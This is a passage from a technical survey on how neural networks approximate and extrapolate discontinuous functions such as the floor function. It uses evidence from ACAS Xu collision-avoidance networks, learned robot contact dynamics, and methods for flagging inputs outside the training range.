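A combination of lines and waves also suits the floor function, which equals x − 1/2 plus a series of sine waves. The first ten waves, with exact periods, give a mean squared error of 0.0048 between 0 and 10, and the same error between 1,000,000 and 1,000,010. But if every learned period is wrong by 0.1%, the slowest wave is half a cycle out of step at x = 500, and the tenth is half a cycle out at x = 50.

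Ziyin and colleagues fitted a rectangular wave, which jumps between two levels. The Snake networks continued the wave outside the training range, and larger values of a worked better. This experiment directly tests extrapolation of a function with jumps, but the results appear only as plots. The researchers recommend values of a from 5 to 50 for data expected to be periodic, and about 0.5 for ordinary tasks such as classifying images.

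They also trained networks on 25 measurements of one person's body temperature over ten days. The ReLU and tanh networks predicted temperatures above 39 °C twenty days after the data ended. The Snake network stayed within the normal range and placed the daily peak at about 4 p.m. and the minimum at about 4 a.m., although the data included no measurements from the early morning. There were no later measurements to test these predictions, so the evidence for the Snake network's predictions is that they agree with what doctors know about body temperature.

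### Placing the input on a circle

Changing a network's input can supply a period without changing its units. Aguilar and colleagues trained two versions of a network on the sine between −π and π, one given x and the other given the pair (sin x, cos x). Outside that range, the error was 155.9% with x and 0.3% with the pair. Inside it, both versions had an error of 0.3%, so the ordinary test did not reveal the difference.

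The pair gives the position of x on a circle, where x and x + 2π are the same point, so every test input matches a point the network was trained on. The same change cut the error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, from 226.2% to 0.1% with no update to its weights.

The suitable input for computing the fractional part of x is the pair (cos 2πx, sin 2πx), which repeats whenever x increases by 1. The inputs 0.37 and 14.37 both become (−0.68, 0.73), so a network that outputs 0.37 for the first must also output 0.37 for the second. Training examples from 0 to 1 cover every value the pair can take. Subtracting the fractional part from x gives the floor, as in 14.37 − 0.37 = 14.

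The fractional part still has a jump on the circle, where it falls from nearly 1 to 0 at the point (1, 0), and a continuous network needs a ramp there. The network therefore makes the same errors near every whole number, whether 1 or 1,000, but its error no longer grows with distance. Supplying the period fixes only extrapolation. Supplying a finite number of jumps fixes only the fit near those jumps, whereas a floor unit supplies both the period and the jumps.

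A neural network can extrapolate badly even when the data are transformed to make the function linear. Aguilar and colleagues also trained models on noisy examples of x² between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. The logarithm of x² is a linear function of the logarithm of x. A linear model given both logarithms had an error of 3.2%, but a neural network given them had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than the 85.1% of a network given x. Taking logarithms makes large inputs smaller but still leaves them outside the training range, whereas placing them on the circle brings them back inside it.

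### Comparison units

A rule with a single threshold needs a comparison rather than a period. One way to compare two numbers is to subtract one from the other and check the sign of the result.

A network unit can approximate a comparison of a and b by passing a − b through tanh, a smooth version of the sign function. The unit can in principle compare numbers far larger than any in its training data, because its output depends only on their difference.

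The value of tanh(10·(a − b)) is practically −1 when b exceeds a by 1, whether the numbers are 3 and 4 or 3,000,000 and 3,000,001. But the weights on a and b must be almost exactly equal in size. A unit that computes a − 0.999b outputs −0.989 for 10 and 11, which has the correct sign because 10 is smaller. For 1,000,000 and 1,000,500, it outputs +500.5, which wrongly indicates that the first number is larger.

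One comparison gives one step, so a fixed set of comparisons reproduces only a finite staircase. A network that can repeat a comparison can extend the staircase by subtracting 1 from x for as long as the result is not negative and counting the subtractions. For 14.37, it subtracts 14 times, and that count is the floor. The loop plays the same role as the period of a sine wave, because it applies one learned rule at every step.

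### Structure supplied by people or learned from data

In the clearest successes, the designer already knew something important about the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave their model all the levels of the staircase, and Aguilar and colleagues gave theirs the period of the sine. Della Santa and Pieraccini advise placing jumping layers near the input if the boundary is almost straight and near the output if it is strongly curved, so the designer needs some idea of the boundary's shape.

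A wrong assumption can lead to large errors. When the true function was the polynomial that imitates sin(x) between −π and π, the network with circular inputs had an error of 99.8% outside that interval. For the x² data, assuming exponential growth instead of a power law produced an error of more than 9,999%.

Some details can still be learned once the general form is fixed. Della Santa and Pieraccini's networks learned the positions of jumps from examples. Ziyin and colleagues fitted weekly temperatures on a Pacific island with the parameter a learned in training, and the network continued the yearly cycle with the correct period. On a dataset of house prices, Kratsios and Zamanlooy compared a partition found by their algorithm with one that experts commonly use. The learned partition gave a slightly lower average error, about $31,300 against $31,750, so learning can produce a partition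 at least as good as one made by people.

A similar calculation works for the floor function. Suppose a model has built-in, equally spaced steps of height 1 and has to learn only their spacing and starting point. To fit the 100 examples at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 9.9, the spacing must be between 0.99 and 1.0125. At x = 100, every such model that fits the examples outputs a whole number from 98 to 101, so its error is at most 2, compared with 91 for the smallest-penalty ReLU network. A simple search over spacings could find such a model, even where gradient descent has trouble with the frequency.

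The same examples fit a staircase that stops at 9 equally well, so they do not test the assumption that the steps continue. Pretraining on other data can supply such an assumption, as it did for the forecasting model that continued both the sine and its polynomial imitation as waves. It does not always supply the right one, since TabPFN was also pretrained but continued the sine wave correctly only after a person mapped the input onto a circle.

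## Evidence from aircraft collision avoidance and robot contact

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a target function to test a network. In aircraft collision avoidance and robotics, the application determines the target. Networks have had to approximate a table of commands for aircraft and the physics of impact for robots, and both targets change abruptly.

### The ACAS Xu score table

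ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, tells an aircraft how to avoid another, called the intruder. Every second it issues one of five commands, known as advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no turn, and the other four require a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

The designers built a table of scores for each advisory in millions of situations. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system looks up the nearest situation in the table and issues the advisory with the highest score. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and a reduced version with 120 million situations still needed more than 2 GB.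 Older aircraft computers, which are expensive to replace and recertify, can hold about 120 MB.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced the table with a ReLU network that computes the five scores. The network needed 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each has about 11,000 parameters, and only one runs at a time, so the system is slightly faster than the table. Switching between networks also lets the scores jump when the previous advisory changes, so no single network has to fit those jumps.

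### Continuous scores and discontinuous advice

Each network's scores change continuously with its inputs, but the advisory jumps when one score overtakes another. The network therefore doesn't need a steep ramp between "clear of conflict" and "weak left". Implicit models jump in the same way.

However, small errors in the scores can change the command. Suppose the correct scores are −2.00 for clear of conflict and −2.05 for weak left. If the network computes −2.03 and −2.02, each score is off by only 0.03, but the aircraft turns left instead of flying straight on. In many situations, the two best scores in the table are this close.

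Mean squared error penalizes such an error like any other. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which increases the penalty when the network underestimates the best advisory's score or overestimates another advisory's score. The increase is four times as large for the best advisory, because each situation has one best advisory and four others. With this loss, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% for ordinary mean squared error. It disagreed with the table in only 2.02% of all situations, including the many that require no turn.

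The scores themselves also contained a jump. If the aircraft was already turning and the projected flight paths came within 4,000 feet of each other, the table subtracted a penalty from the score for "clear of conflict". Far from the intruder, the score dropped from about 0 to −15 or lower, creating a sharp-edged band of low scores. The small networks fitted the band badly, and their errors spread to situations well away from it. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had the software subtract it from the network's output with an exact formula.

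The system adjusts the scores during flight, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best score and the others, so these adjustments had too little effect. Julian and colleagues corrected this with a second change, which used the adjusted scores to decide which advisory the loss should treat as best.

They tested each version on 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise:

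| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn | Encounters with an interrupted alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score table | 1.472 | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks | 1.846 | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| 45 networks, penalty applied by formula | 1.564 | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Same, trained with adjusted best advisories | 1.451 | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. Removing one jump from the training target eliminated about three quarters of this excess, which is direct evidence that a jump inside the training range can harm a network's performance in use. The final networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table. If all encounters counted equally, the difference would be 21 in 10 million, which could be due to chance.

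A network's continuity can also help. The table treats every situation like its nearest grid point, so its scores jump halfway between grid points even where the underlying scores vary smoothly. Julian and colleagues say the networks did better than the table in some encounters because they interpolate more smoothly.

### Checking the aircraft and network together

The 45 networks became a standard test for software that proves properties of neural networks. One property is that the network commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), programs had 116 seconds to check each of 186 combinations of a network and a property. (The published networks choose the lowest output instead of the highest, which is equivalent to reversing the sign of the scores.)

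Properties like this concern a single advisory. Checking whether the aircraft avoid each other requires following the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked this loop under favourable assumptions. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the unmanned aircraft kept a constant speed and followed every advisory exactly and immediately.

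Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network.
2. Take all the states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and calculate where they could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
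4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active.
5. If such a starting point exists, simulate the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, repeat the search with a finer grid.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred without rounding. In one, the intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the unmanned aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, was already moving out of the intruder's path. But the network's advisories turned the aircraft right for almost a minute, back into that path. The two came within 254 feet of each other and would not have collided without the advisories.

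Another collision involved a jump in the input. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees. An intruder behind the aircraft can move from −179 to 179 degrees, a real change of 2 degrees but a change of 358 in the input. As the angle wrapped around, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, and the aircraft collided a few seconds later. Bak and Tran consider the wraparound the likely cause. The angle also wrapped around in the encounter with the intruder approaching from behind, but the advisory stayed the same. Giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle would remove this jump.

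Random simulation rarely produces such failures. In 1.5 million random encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when the altitude difference was changing. Most of the collisions involved a slow unmanned aircraft and a fast intruder. The backward search also found collisions at combinations of speeds for which 150 million simulations had produced none.

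These failures happened within the ranges of distance, speed and angle for which the networks were trained. One collision began at the edge of the distance range. The network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within 60,760 feet, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Beyond that distance the system issues "clear of conflict" without using a network, so this collision was not a failure of extrapolation. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably require retraining.

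The networks copied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the collisions do not show that the later, standardised system is unsafe. They also do not show that compression caused the failures, because Bak and Tran analysed only the networks and not the original table, which might give the same bad advice in these encounters.

### Guarantees for part of the range

Bak and Tran checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved that no collisions occur for unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers the system with rounded inputs, checked once per second, but not the original networks between grid points, where the advisory could differ.

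Other methods handle continuous inputs by dividing them into cells. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) uses verification software to find every advisory a network could issue in a cell. If a boundary between advisories crosses the cell, the method assumes that the worst one could occur anywhere in it. This overestimates the danger, so the program keeps splitting such cells until each has only one advisory or reaches a minimum size, which means most of the work is near the jumps. The method gives an upper bound on the probability of a collision for networks loosely based on ACAS X.

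*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) compares a network's advisories with a set of manoeuvres already proved safe, which lets it cover flights of unlimited length. The method can either prove a controller safe or list every counterexample. Its main test case is a system that advises aircraft to climb or descend.

### Exact tables and corrected networks

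In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) shrink the tables while reproducing the advisories exactly. They write each grid point's position in binary. A binary decision diagram then branches on one bit at a time, with one branch for 0 and another for 1, until it reaches an advisory. When two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the shared part only once. Many branches can be merged this way because neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory.

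This reduced each of five 944 MB tables to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory on the grid. Part of the reduction comes from discarding the scores, since the advisories alone would take about 90 MB per table at one byte each. Without scores, the diagrams cannot handle several intruders at once, because the system combines scores across intruders before choosing an advisory.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the earlier neural networks with the tables. The networks matched 92–99% of the clear-of-conflict advisories but only 57–70% of the turns, much lower than the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported. Some of the mismatch between the networks and the tables may reflect changes in the system, because the networks were trained on the prototype's table, while Boniol and colleagues used larger tables and cite the 2020 standard.

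Researchers had proposed ten properties for checking the networks, but four fail in at least one of the exact tables, so a network that copied the tables perfectly would fail those too.

A safety net, in this field, is a neural network combined with a list of its mistakes. After training, a program runs the network at every grid point and stores the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation is not on it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems:

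| System | Network correct | Networks | List of corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal turns | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined systems are correct at every grid point, and in flight the software rounds each situation to the nearest grid point. This leaves only a finite set of inputs, so the half-jump bound does not apply.

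Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with at least 4 GiB for a table-based ACAS X, but the simplified systems are much smaller, with about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points. A plain list of advisories, at one byte per point, would take about 2.1 and 34.8 MiB, less than either safety net. The vertical system's list of corrections is large mainly because of how the software stores it, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. The experiment therefore shows how to guarantee correct advisories, but it does not yet save a worthwhile amount of memory.

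Training the networks to predict only the best advisory, instead of all the scores, greatly reduced the number of corrections, especially for small networks. Christensen and colleagues also suspect that angles wrapping at 180 degrees caused errors in the horizontal system. Their evidence is mixed. In the initial comparison of designs, the horizontal networks made more errors than the vertical networks, whose inputs include no angles, but the final horizontal networks made fewer. They leave a test with the sines and cosines of the angles to future work.

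### Why velocity jumps on impact

When a falling object hits the floor, its position changes continuously but its velocity jumps. A rigid object cannot pass through a rigid floor, so its downward velocity must become zero or reverse at the moment of contact. *The Nonsmooth Impact Direction (NSID) of Robotic Systems* (2026) explains that the contact force in this idealised model is infinitely large for an infinitely short time. The impulse, which is the product of force and time, stays finite and determines the change in velocity. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) distinguishes an impact like this from lasting contact, in which the object rests or slides on the surface and its velocity into the surface stays zero.

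Real materials deform slightly, so the velocity takes a very short time to change. A camera or simulator that records the motion at intervals may capture only the velocities before and after the change.

When an object may hit the floor, its next velocity can jump as its current state varies. Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, give an example in which a small mass starts 1 metre above the floor with upward velocity v, and a model must predict its velocity one second later. Without the floor, its height would then be v − 3.905 metres. If v is at least 3.905 metres per second, the mass is still in the air with velocity v − 9.81. If v is smaller, it has landed and its velocity is 0. The correct velocity jumps between 0 and −5.905 at this threshold, so every continuous model is wrong by at least 2.95 metres per second somewhere near it.

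### Changing only the stiffness

Stiffness measures how strongly a surface resists being pressed in. The stiffer the contact, the more abruptly the velocity changes. To isolate this effect, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, simulated a 10 cm cube thrown onto floors with stiffnesses of 100, 300 and 2,500 in the simulator's units. They adjusted the damping to match the stiffness and kept everything else the same. The typical time for a contact to settle is about one over the square root of the stiffness, which is 0.1 seconds (about fifteen simulation steps) for the softest floor and 0.02 seconds (about three steps) for the hardest.

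The networks predicted the cube's next velocity from its 16 most recent states, which contained small measurement errors. A stiffer contact magnifies these errors, so even a perfect model predicts less accurately. Parmar and colleagues measured this unavoidable error by running the simulator itself from the noisy states. They then separated the network's remaining error into two parts:

- **Training:** With plenty of data, the error on the training examples beyond the simulator's own error was nearly 10 times as large for the hard floor as for the soft one.
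- **Generalisation:** The additional error on new examples was also about 10 times as large. Increasing the data from 50 to 5,000 throws reduced it by a factor of more than 100 for the softer floors but less than 10 for the hard one.

The networks predicted about a third of a second ahead by repeatedly feeding their outputs back in. A network trained on 5,000 throws onto the hard floor did worse than one trained on 50 throws onto the soft floor, so the hard floor required at least 100 times as much data for the same accuracy.

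Weight decay helped on the two softer floors, but the best value for the hard floor was zero. This fits the theory that penalising large weights widens ramps. *Simultaneous Learning of Contact and Continuous Dynamics* (2023) likewise describes how the penalty makes contact unrealistically soft, while a network that captures stiff contact becomes extremely sensitive to its input.

The test throws came from the same distribution as the training throws, so the errors occurred inside the training range. The simulated velocity never actually jumps, because even the hard floor gives way by 12 mm, so a steep but continuous change is enough to cause these errors. Parmar and colleagues point out that real rigid objects are much stiffer, so the problem may be worse on real robots. They studied only one simulated object, without a robot moving it.

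### Learning the distance to the surface

ContactNets, the method of Pfrommer and colleagues, learns the signed distance between the object and the surface instead of fitting the jump in velocity. This distance is positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap, and it changes smoothly through an impact. In the example of the falling mass, it is the height of the mass minus the height of the floor, so the model has to learn only the floor's height.

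During training, the method searches for contact forces that explain each observed change in velocity. It penalises forces that do not match the observed change, forces between objects that are not touching, motion into the surface, and friction that does not oppose sliding. The error is smooth even though the velocity jumps, so gradient descent can adjust the learned distance. To make a prediction, a physics solver calculates the forces needed to prevent overlap, which make the velocity jump.

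An error in the learned distance moves the jump without blurring it. If the estimated floor in the example is 1 cm too high, the threshold for v moves from 3.905 to 3.915. The model is wrong only between these values, where it predicts that the mass has landed and is off by about 5.9 metres per second.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on 570 real throws of an acrylic cube onto a wooden surface. With 32 training throws, ContactNets predicted position at least about as well as an ordinary network trained on 256, and it predicted rotation better. The ordinary network's predicted cube sank into the surface by more than 20% of its width on average, and more data did not noticeably help. The predicted cube sank by an average of just under 2% of its width in the version of ContactNets that describes the cube by its corners.

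This version also had much more prior knowledge. It assumed a flat floor, no bouncing and a rigid object with corners, and it started from noisy versions of the true geometry. The ordinary network was given the cube's mass and the forces other than contact, but nothing about the cube's shape. The comparison therefore tests all the physical assumptions together, not just the advantage of learning a smooth distance. When Pfrommer and colleagues tried to learn the distance with a neural network instead of the corner-based description, training was difficult. The network could start with a surface above the cube instead of below it.

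The sinking cube shows how an error at a jump can lead to extrapolation. The ordinary network first makes an error inside the training range, where it predicts too little upward impulse at impact. The predicted cube then sinks below the surface, and this impossible state becomes the network's next input. The network was not trained on such states, so its later predictions get worse. ContactNets largely avoids them because its solver pushes overlapping objects apart.

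The corner-based version should also work for throws that start higher than those in training, as long as its physical assumptions hold, because the distance from a corner to a flat floor is a linear function of the corner's height. Pfrommer and colleagues did not test this, since their training and test throws came from the same set of experiments.

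## Whether a model can signal that an input lies outside its training range

A network that outputs 9 for floor(100) would do less harm if it also signaled that 100 is far from its training data. An ordinary regression network cannot do this, because its only output is the prediction. A classifier also outputs a confidence, but in a ReLU classifier this confidence usually rises as the input moves away from the training data.

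### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities. The probability of class k is e^(sₖ) divided by the sum of e^(sᵣ) over all classes, and the confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction from the origin. The argument is short:

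1. As an input moves outwards in a straight line, it eventually enters a last linear region that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, every score is a linear function of distance, and one class's score has the largest slope.
3. The lead of that class over every other class therefore grows in proportion to distance, and its probability approaches 1.

Suppose a network sorts numbers from 0 to 10 into ten classes by their floor. To the right of the last breakpoint, the score of class 9 exceeds that of class 8 by x − 9, and the other classes have negligible scores. The confidence in class 9 is 62% at x = 9.5, where 9 is correct. It rises to 95% at x = 12 and 99.995% at x = 19, where no class is correct.

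The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the last region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the problem farther from the training data. With a constant of 10, the network in the example reaches 99.995% confidence at x = 109.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each class's score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs. All the bumps fade towards zero far from the data, so the classes approach equal probability. Hein and colleagues calculate how far an input must be from the data for the probabilities to be nearly equal. For example, with ten classes, bumps of the form e^(−distance²), and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 100 in total, every probability is between 9% and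 11% when the nearest training input is at least 2.64 away.

One proposed method for ReLU networks adds noise images to the training data and penalises any confidence on them. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the change that raises confidence most, then trains on the altered image. An ordinary network trained on small photographs in ten classes had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise and 100% on noise altered in this way. The stronger version reduced these averages to 10.0% and 11.2%, with no loss of accuracy on real photographs.

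But the theorem still applies to the improved network. When Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by a growing factor, the ordinary network typically reached 99.9% confidence at a factor of 8.1 and the improved one at 45.3. These enlarged inputs are not valid images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but a network that rounds arbitrary numbers can receive valid inputs of any size.

Another remedy, proposed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), is to replace the last layer's fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over possible weights. The leading class's advantage still grows in proportion to distance from the data, but so does its standard deviation, so the confidence levels off below 100%. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*,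 point out that this level can still be too high, so they add a term whose variance grows as the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the advantage, and confidence far from the data falls to that of a random guess.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

For numerical predictions, a common warning signal comes from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Their average output is the prediction, and a wide spread among the outputs signals uncertainty. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* that this method never compares an input with the training data. It detects an unfamiliar input only if the networks happen to give different outputs for it.

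Networks trained on a staircase function may all extrapolate in the same way. Suppose five networks learn floor(x) from 100 examples between 0 and 9.9, and each continues the last plateau beyond that range. At x = 100, all five output 9, so the spread of their predictions is zero even though each is off by 91.

Real networks would have slightly different tails. If their slopes beyond 9.9 are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the spread grows with distance, but much more slowly than the error:

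| x | Average output | Standard deviation of outputs | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 45 | 9 | 0.50 | 36 |
| 100 | 9 | 1.27 | 91 |

An alarm threshold low enough to flag x = 12 would also flag many inputs near the jumps inside the training range. There, the networks may place a ramp at slightly different points between two examples, which can produce a spread of several tenths in their outputs.

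Networks trained on smooth functions showed the same kind of agreement. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and tested it at larger distances than in training. The disagreement among the networks was only 9% of the ensemble's error, because all the networks continued in nearly the same straight line.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that disagreement can reflect the training procedure instead of what the data leave unknown. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss determines the labels in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where the labels are unrelated to the toss. More data from the second region would never reveal the result, but a single noiseless observation from the first region would.

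Young tested a noisy version with ensembles of eight small networks. The true uncertainty about the coin's effect was 0.368, on a scale where complete ignorance about a fair coin is 0.693. As training went from 10 to 30,000 steps, the estimate based on disagreement among the networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, because the networks had all learned to give the two outcomes equal probability. Their predictions reflected the uncertainty correctly and would pass any calibration check, but their disagreement greatly understated it.

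Training a network only on a staircase between 0 and 9.9 does not teach it to hedge in this way. Young's second theorem is closer to that case, although it covers only linear models with more parameters than examples. In these models, the spread far from the data is proportional to the size of the random initial weights, whatever the true uncertainty.

Disagreement is more useful inside the training range. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies world models, which predict how a scene changes from one moment to the next. For predictions one step ahead on familiar kinds of scenes, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56. Disagreement ranked errors less accurately for predictions further ahead.

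### Predicted variance on a step function

Other methods run a single model several times on the same input and measure the variance of its outputs. Leaving dropout active during prediction makes the outputs differ between runs. A Bayesian neural network instead draws its weights from a learned distribution for each run. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (Haq, 2026) proposes making this distribution depend on the input, so that the outputs can vary more when the input is unlike the training data.

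Haq compared six models of about 1,000 parameters each on a step from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The training range was centred on the jump, and the test inputs extended beyond that range on both sides. The table shows how much error and variance increased from inside the training range to outside it. Haq's error is the average squared error of the individual sampled outputs, which includes their variance. Subtracting the increase in variance from the increase in error gives the last column, the increase in the squared error of the average output.

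| Model | Increase in Haq's error | Increase in variance | Increase in squared error of the average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 11.3 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Bayesian network | 29.6 | 0.4 | 29.2 |
| Gaussian hypernetwork (one network generates another's weights) | 169.8 | 167.3 | 2.5 |
| FDN, weights depend on the input | 3,820.5 | 1,725.4 | 2,095.1 |
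| FDN, weights depend on the previous layer | 6,529.4 | 6,306.7 | 222.7 |

The Bayesian network gave the worst warning, since its variance hardly rose while its predictions became badly wrong. The ensemble's variance was also too small. Haq emphasises how closely variance and error match in the last model, but this is partly because the error is defined to include the variance, so a very large variance makes up most of the error.

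When the target is always 0 or 1, a variance in the thousands is a clear warning that an input lies outside the training range. But the predictions there are useless, because every model's average output did worse than a constant answer of 1/2, which has a squared error of 0.25. A network whose output stayed flat beyond the training range would have continued both levels correctly, so the outputs of these networks must have sloped there.

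This test had only one jump, inside the training range, so it does not show how the models would respond to a staircase that continues beyond that range. Haq's test on a quadratic function is a better guide to a target that keeps changing. In that test, the ensemble's error rose by 306.2, but its variance rose by only 0.5.

### Distance from the training data

A more direct method is to measure how far an input is from the nearest training example. With one input variable, this requires only the smallest and largest training values. With several, checking each variable's range separately can miss regions that contain no training data. For example, if all the training points have positive coordinates and are between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, each coordinate ranges from 0 to 2.2. The point (2, 2) is within both ranges, but it is 2.83 from the origin and 0.63 from the training region.

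Some methods measure distance between a network's internal signals instead of between its inputs. Tangsali and colleagues attach a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from known points, to a network's last hidden layer. They warn that the network may give an unfamiliar input almost the same internal signals as a familiar one, in which case the variance does not rise. Tanh units can cause this when the input is a single number, because once they have all levelled off, the signals for x = 20 and x = 100 are practically identical.

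Distance from the training data also does not determine the size of the error. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compares five methods trained on one side of a boundary and tested on the other. Errors rose sharply at the boundary, but for three methods the largest error was not at the point furthest from the data. The ensemble's uncertainty followed the pattern of errors more closely than most of the other methods' uncertainty, which simply grew with distance. But the ensemble was overconfident at the boundary itself, where the first wrong plateau of a staircase function can begin.

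### Distant inputs with known answers

Rocha and colleagues argue that distance and disagreement cannot identify which questions the data leave open, because the answer depends on the rule. They tested this on sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points between 1 and 2.2 from the origin and test points between 2.2 and 4.

A program that searched through formulas recovered the exact function from the training data. The sine repeats whenever u = x² + y² increases by 2π, so some distant points have the same value as points in the training region. For example, a point at a distance of 3 has u = 9. Subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which corresponds to a distance of 1.65, well inside the training region. 56.3% of the test points had a match like this, and the formula was correct to about 16 decimal places on them. The other 43.7% had no matching value of u in the training data.

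| Test points | Error of an ensemble of six networks | Average distance to nearest training point | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the data and the period (56.3%) | 4.43 | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Not settled (43.7%) | 4.21 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

The ensemble made large errors on both groups, and its members disagreed far too little for errors of that size. Both warning signals, distance and disagreement, also ranked the groups in the wrong order. In a random pair with one point from each group, the settled point is more distant 69% of the time and has more disagreement 67% of the time. Rocha and colleagues conclude that an alarm based on distance withholds answers exactly where the training data already supply them.

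The conclusion is right for the exact formula but not for the network. The network's error was slightly larger on the settled points, so an alarm that rejected all the distant points would have been correct about the network every time. A distance check is useful because it assumes nothing about the rule. It detects only that the model has no nearby examples, which is what the user of a fitted network needs to know.

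The fractional part is a simpler example. If a network receives x itself and has no training examples near 14.37, an alarm at that input is justified. If the network instead receives the position of x on a circle, 14.37 lands on the same point as 0.37, so its distance from the training data is zero. Using this distance to detect unfamiliar inputs works only if the period is exactly 1. Otherwise, the network will be wrong without triggering the alarm.

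### Checking the input limits

The simplest precaution is to store the training limits with the model and check every input against them. This is more reliable than checking for strange outputs, because a network that reverts to a constant near the training average can give an ordinary number. An output check is worth adding when the range of possible values is known. In the test by Rocha and colleagues, the target was always between −1 and 1, so an output check would have caught the errors above 4.

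Restricting a network to a set input range does not prevent errors within that range. The networks for aircraft collision avoidance run only when aircraft are within a set distance of each other, yet Bak and Tran found collisions that began within that distance. For a rounding network, a separate check can flag inputs close to a known jump, where the output may fall between the two rounded values.

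### Testing just past the boundary

A low error on new inputs from the training range shows that the model is accurate on average for such inputs. It doesn't limit the largest error, which for a continuous network is at least half the height of the jump. Many functions agree on the training range but differ outside it, and a low error doesn't show which of them the model has learned.

The error inside the training range can even be lower for the wrong model. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on a periodic function of several inputs and mapped each input to a point on a circle. With the correct frequency, the error was 0.008 both inside and outside the training range. When the frequency was off by 10%, the error fell to 0.004 inside the range but rose to 0.258 outside it.

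A test on a strip beyond the training range can expose such a model. Holding out the outermost examples of existing data during training can provide this strip. Suppose the smallest-penalty network learns the floor function only from the examples between 0 and 7.9. It outputs 7 for every larger input, so it is wrong by 1 from 8 to 8.9 and by 2 from 9 to 9.9. Its mean squared error on those 20 examples is 2.5, compared with about 0.03 on new inputs between 0 and 8. The line x − 1/2 has a mean squared error of 0.085 on the same strip.

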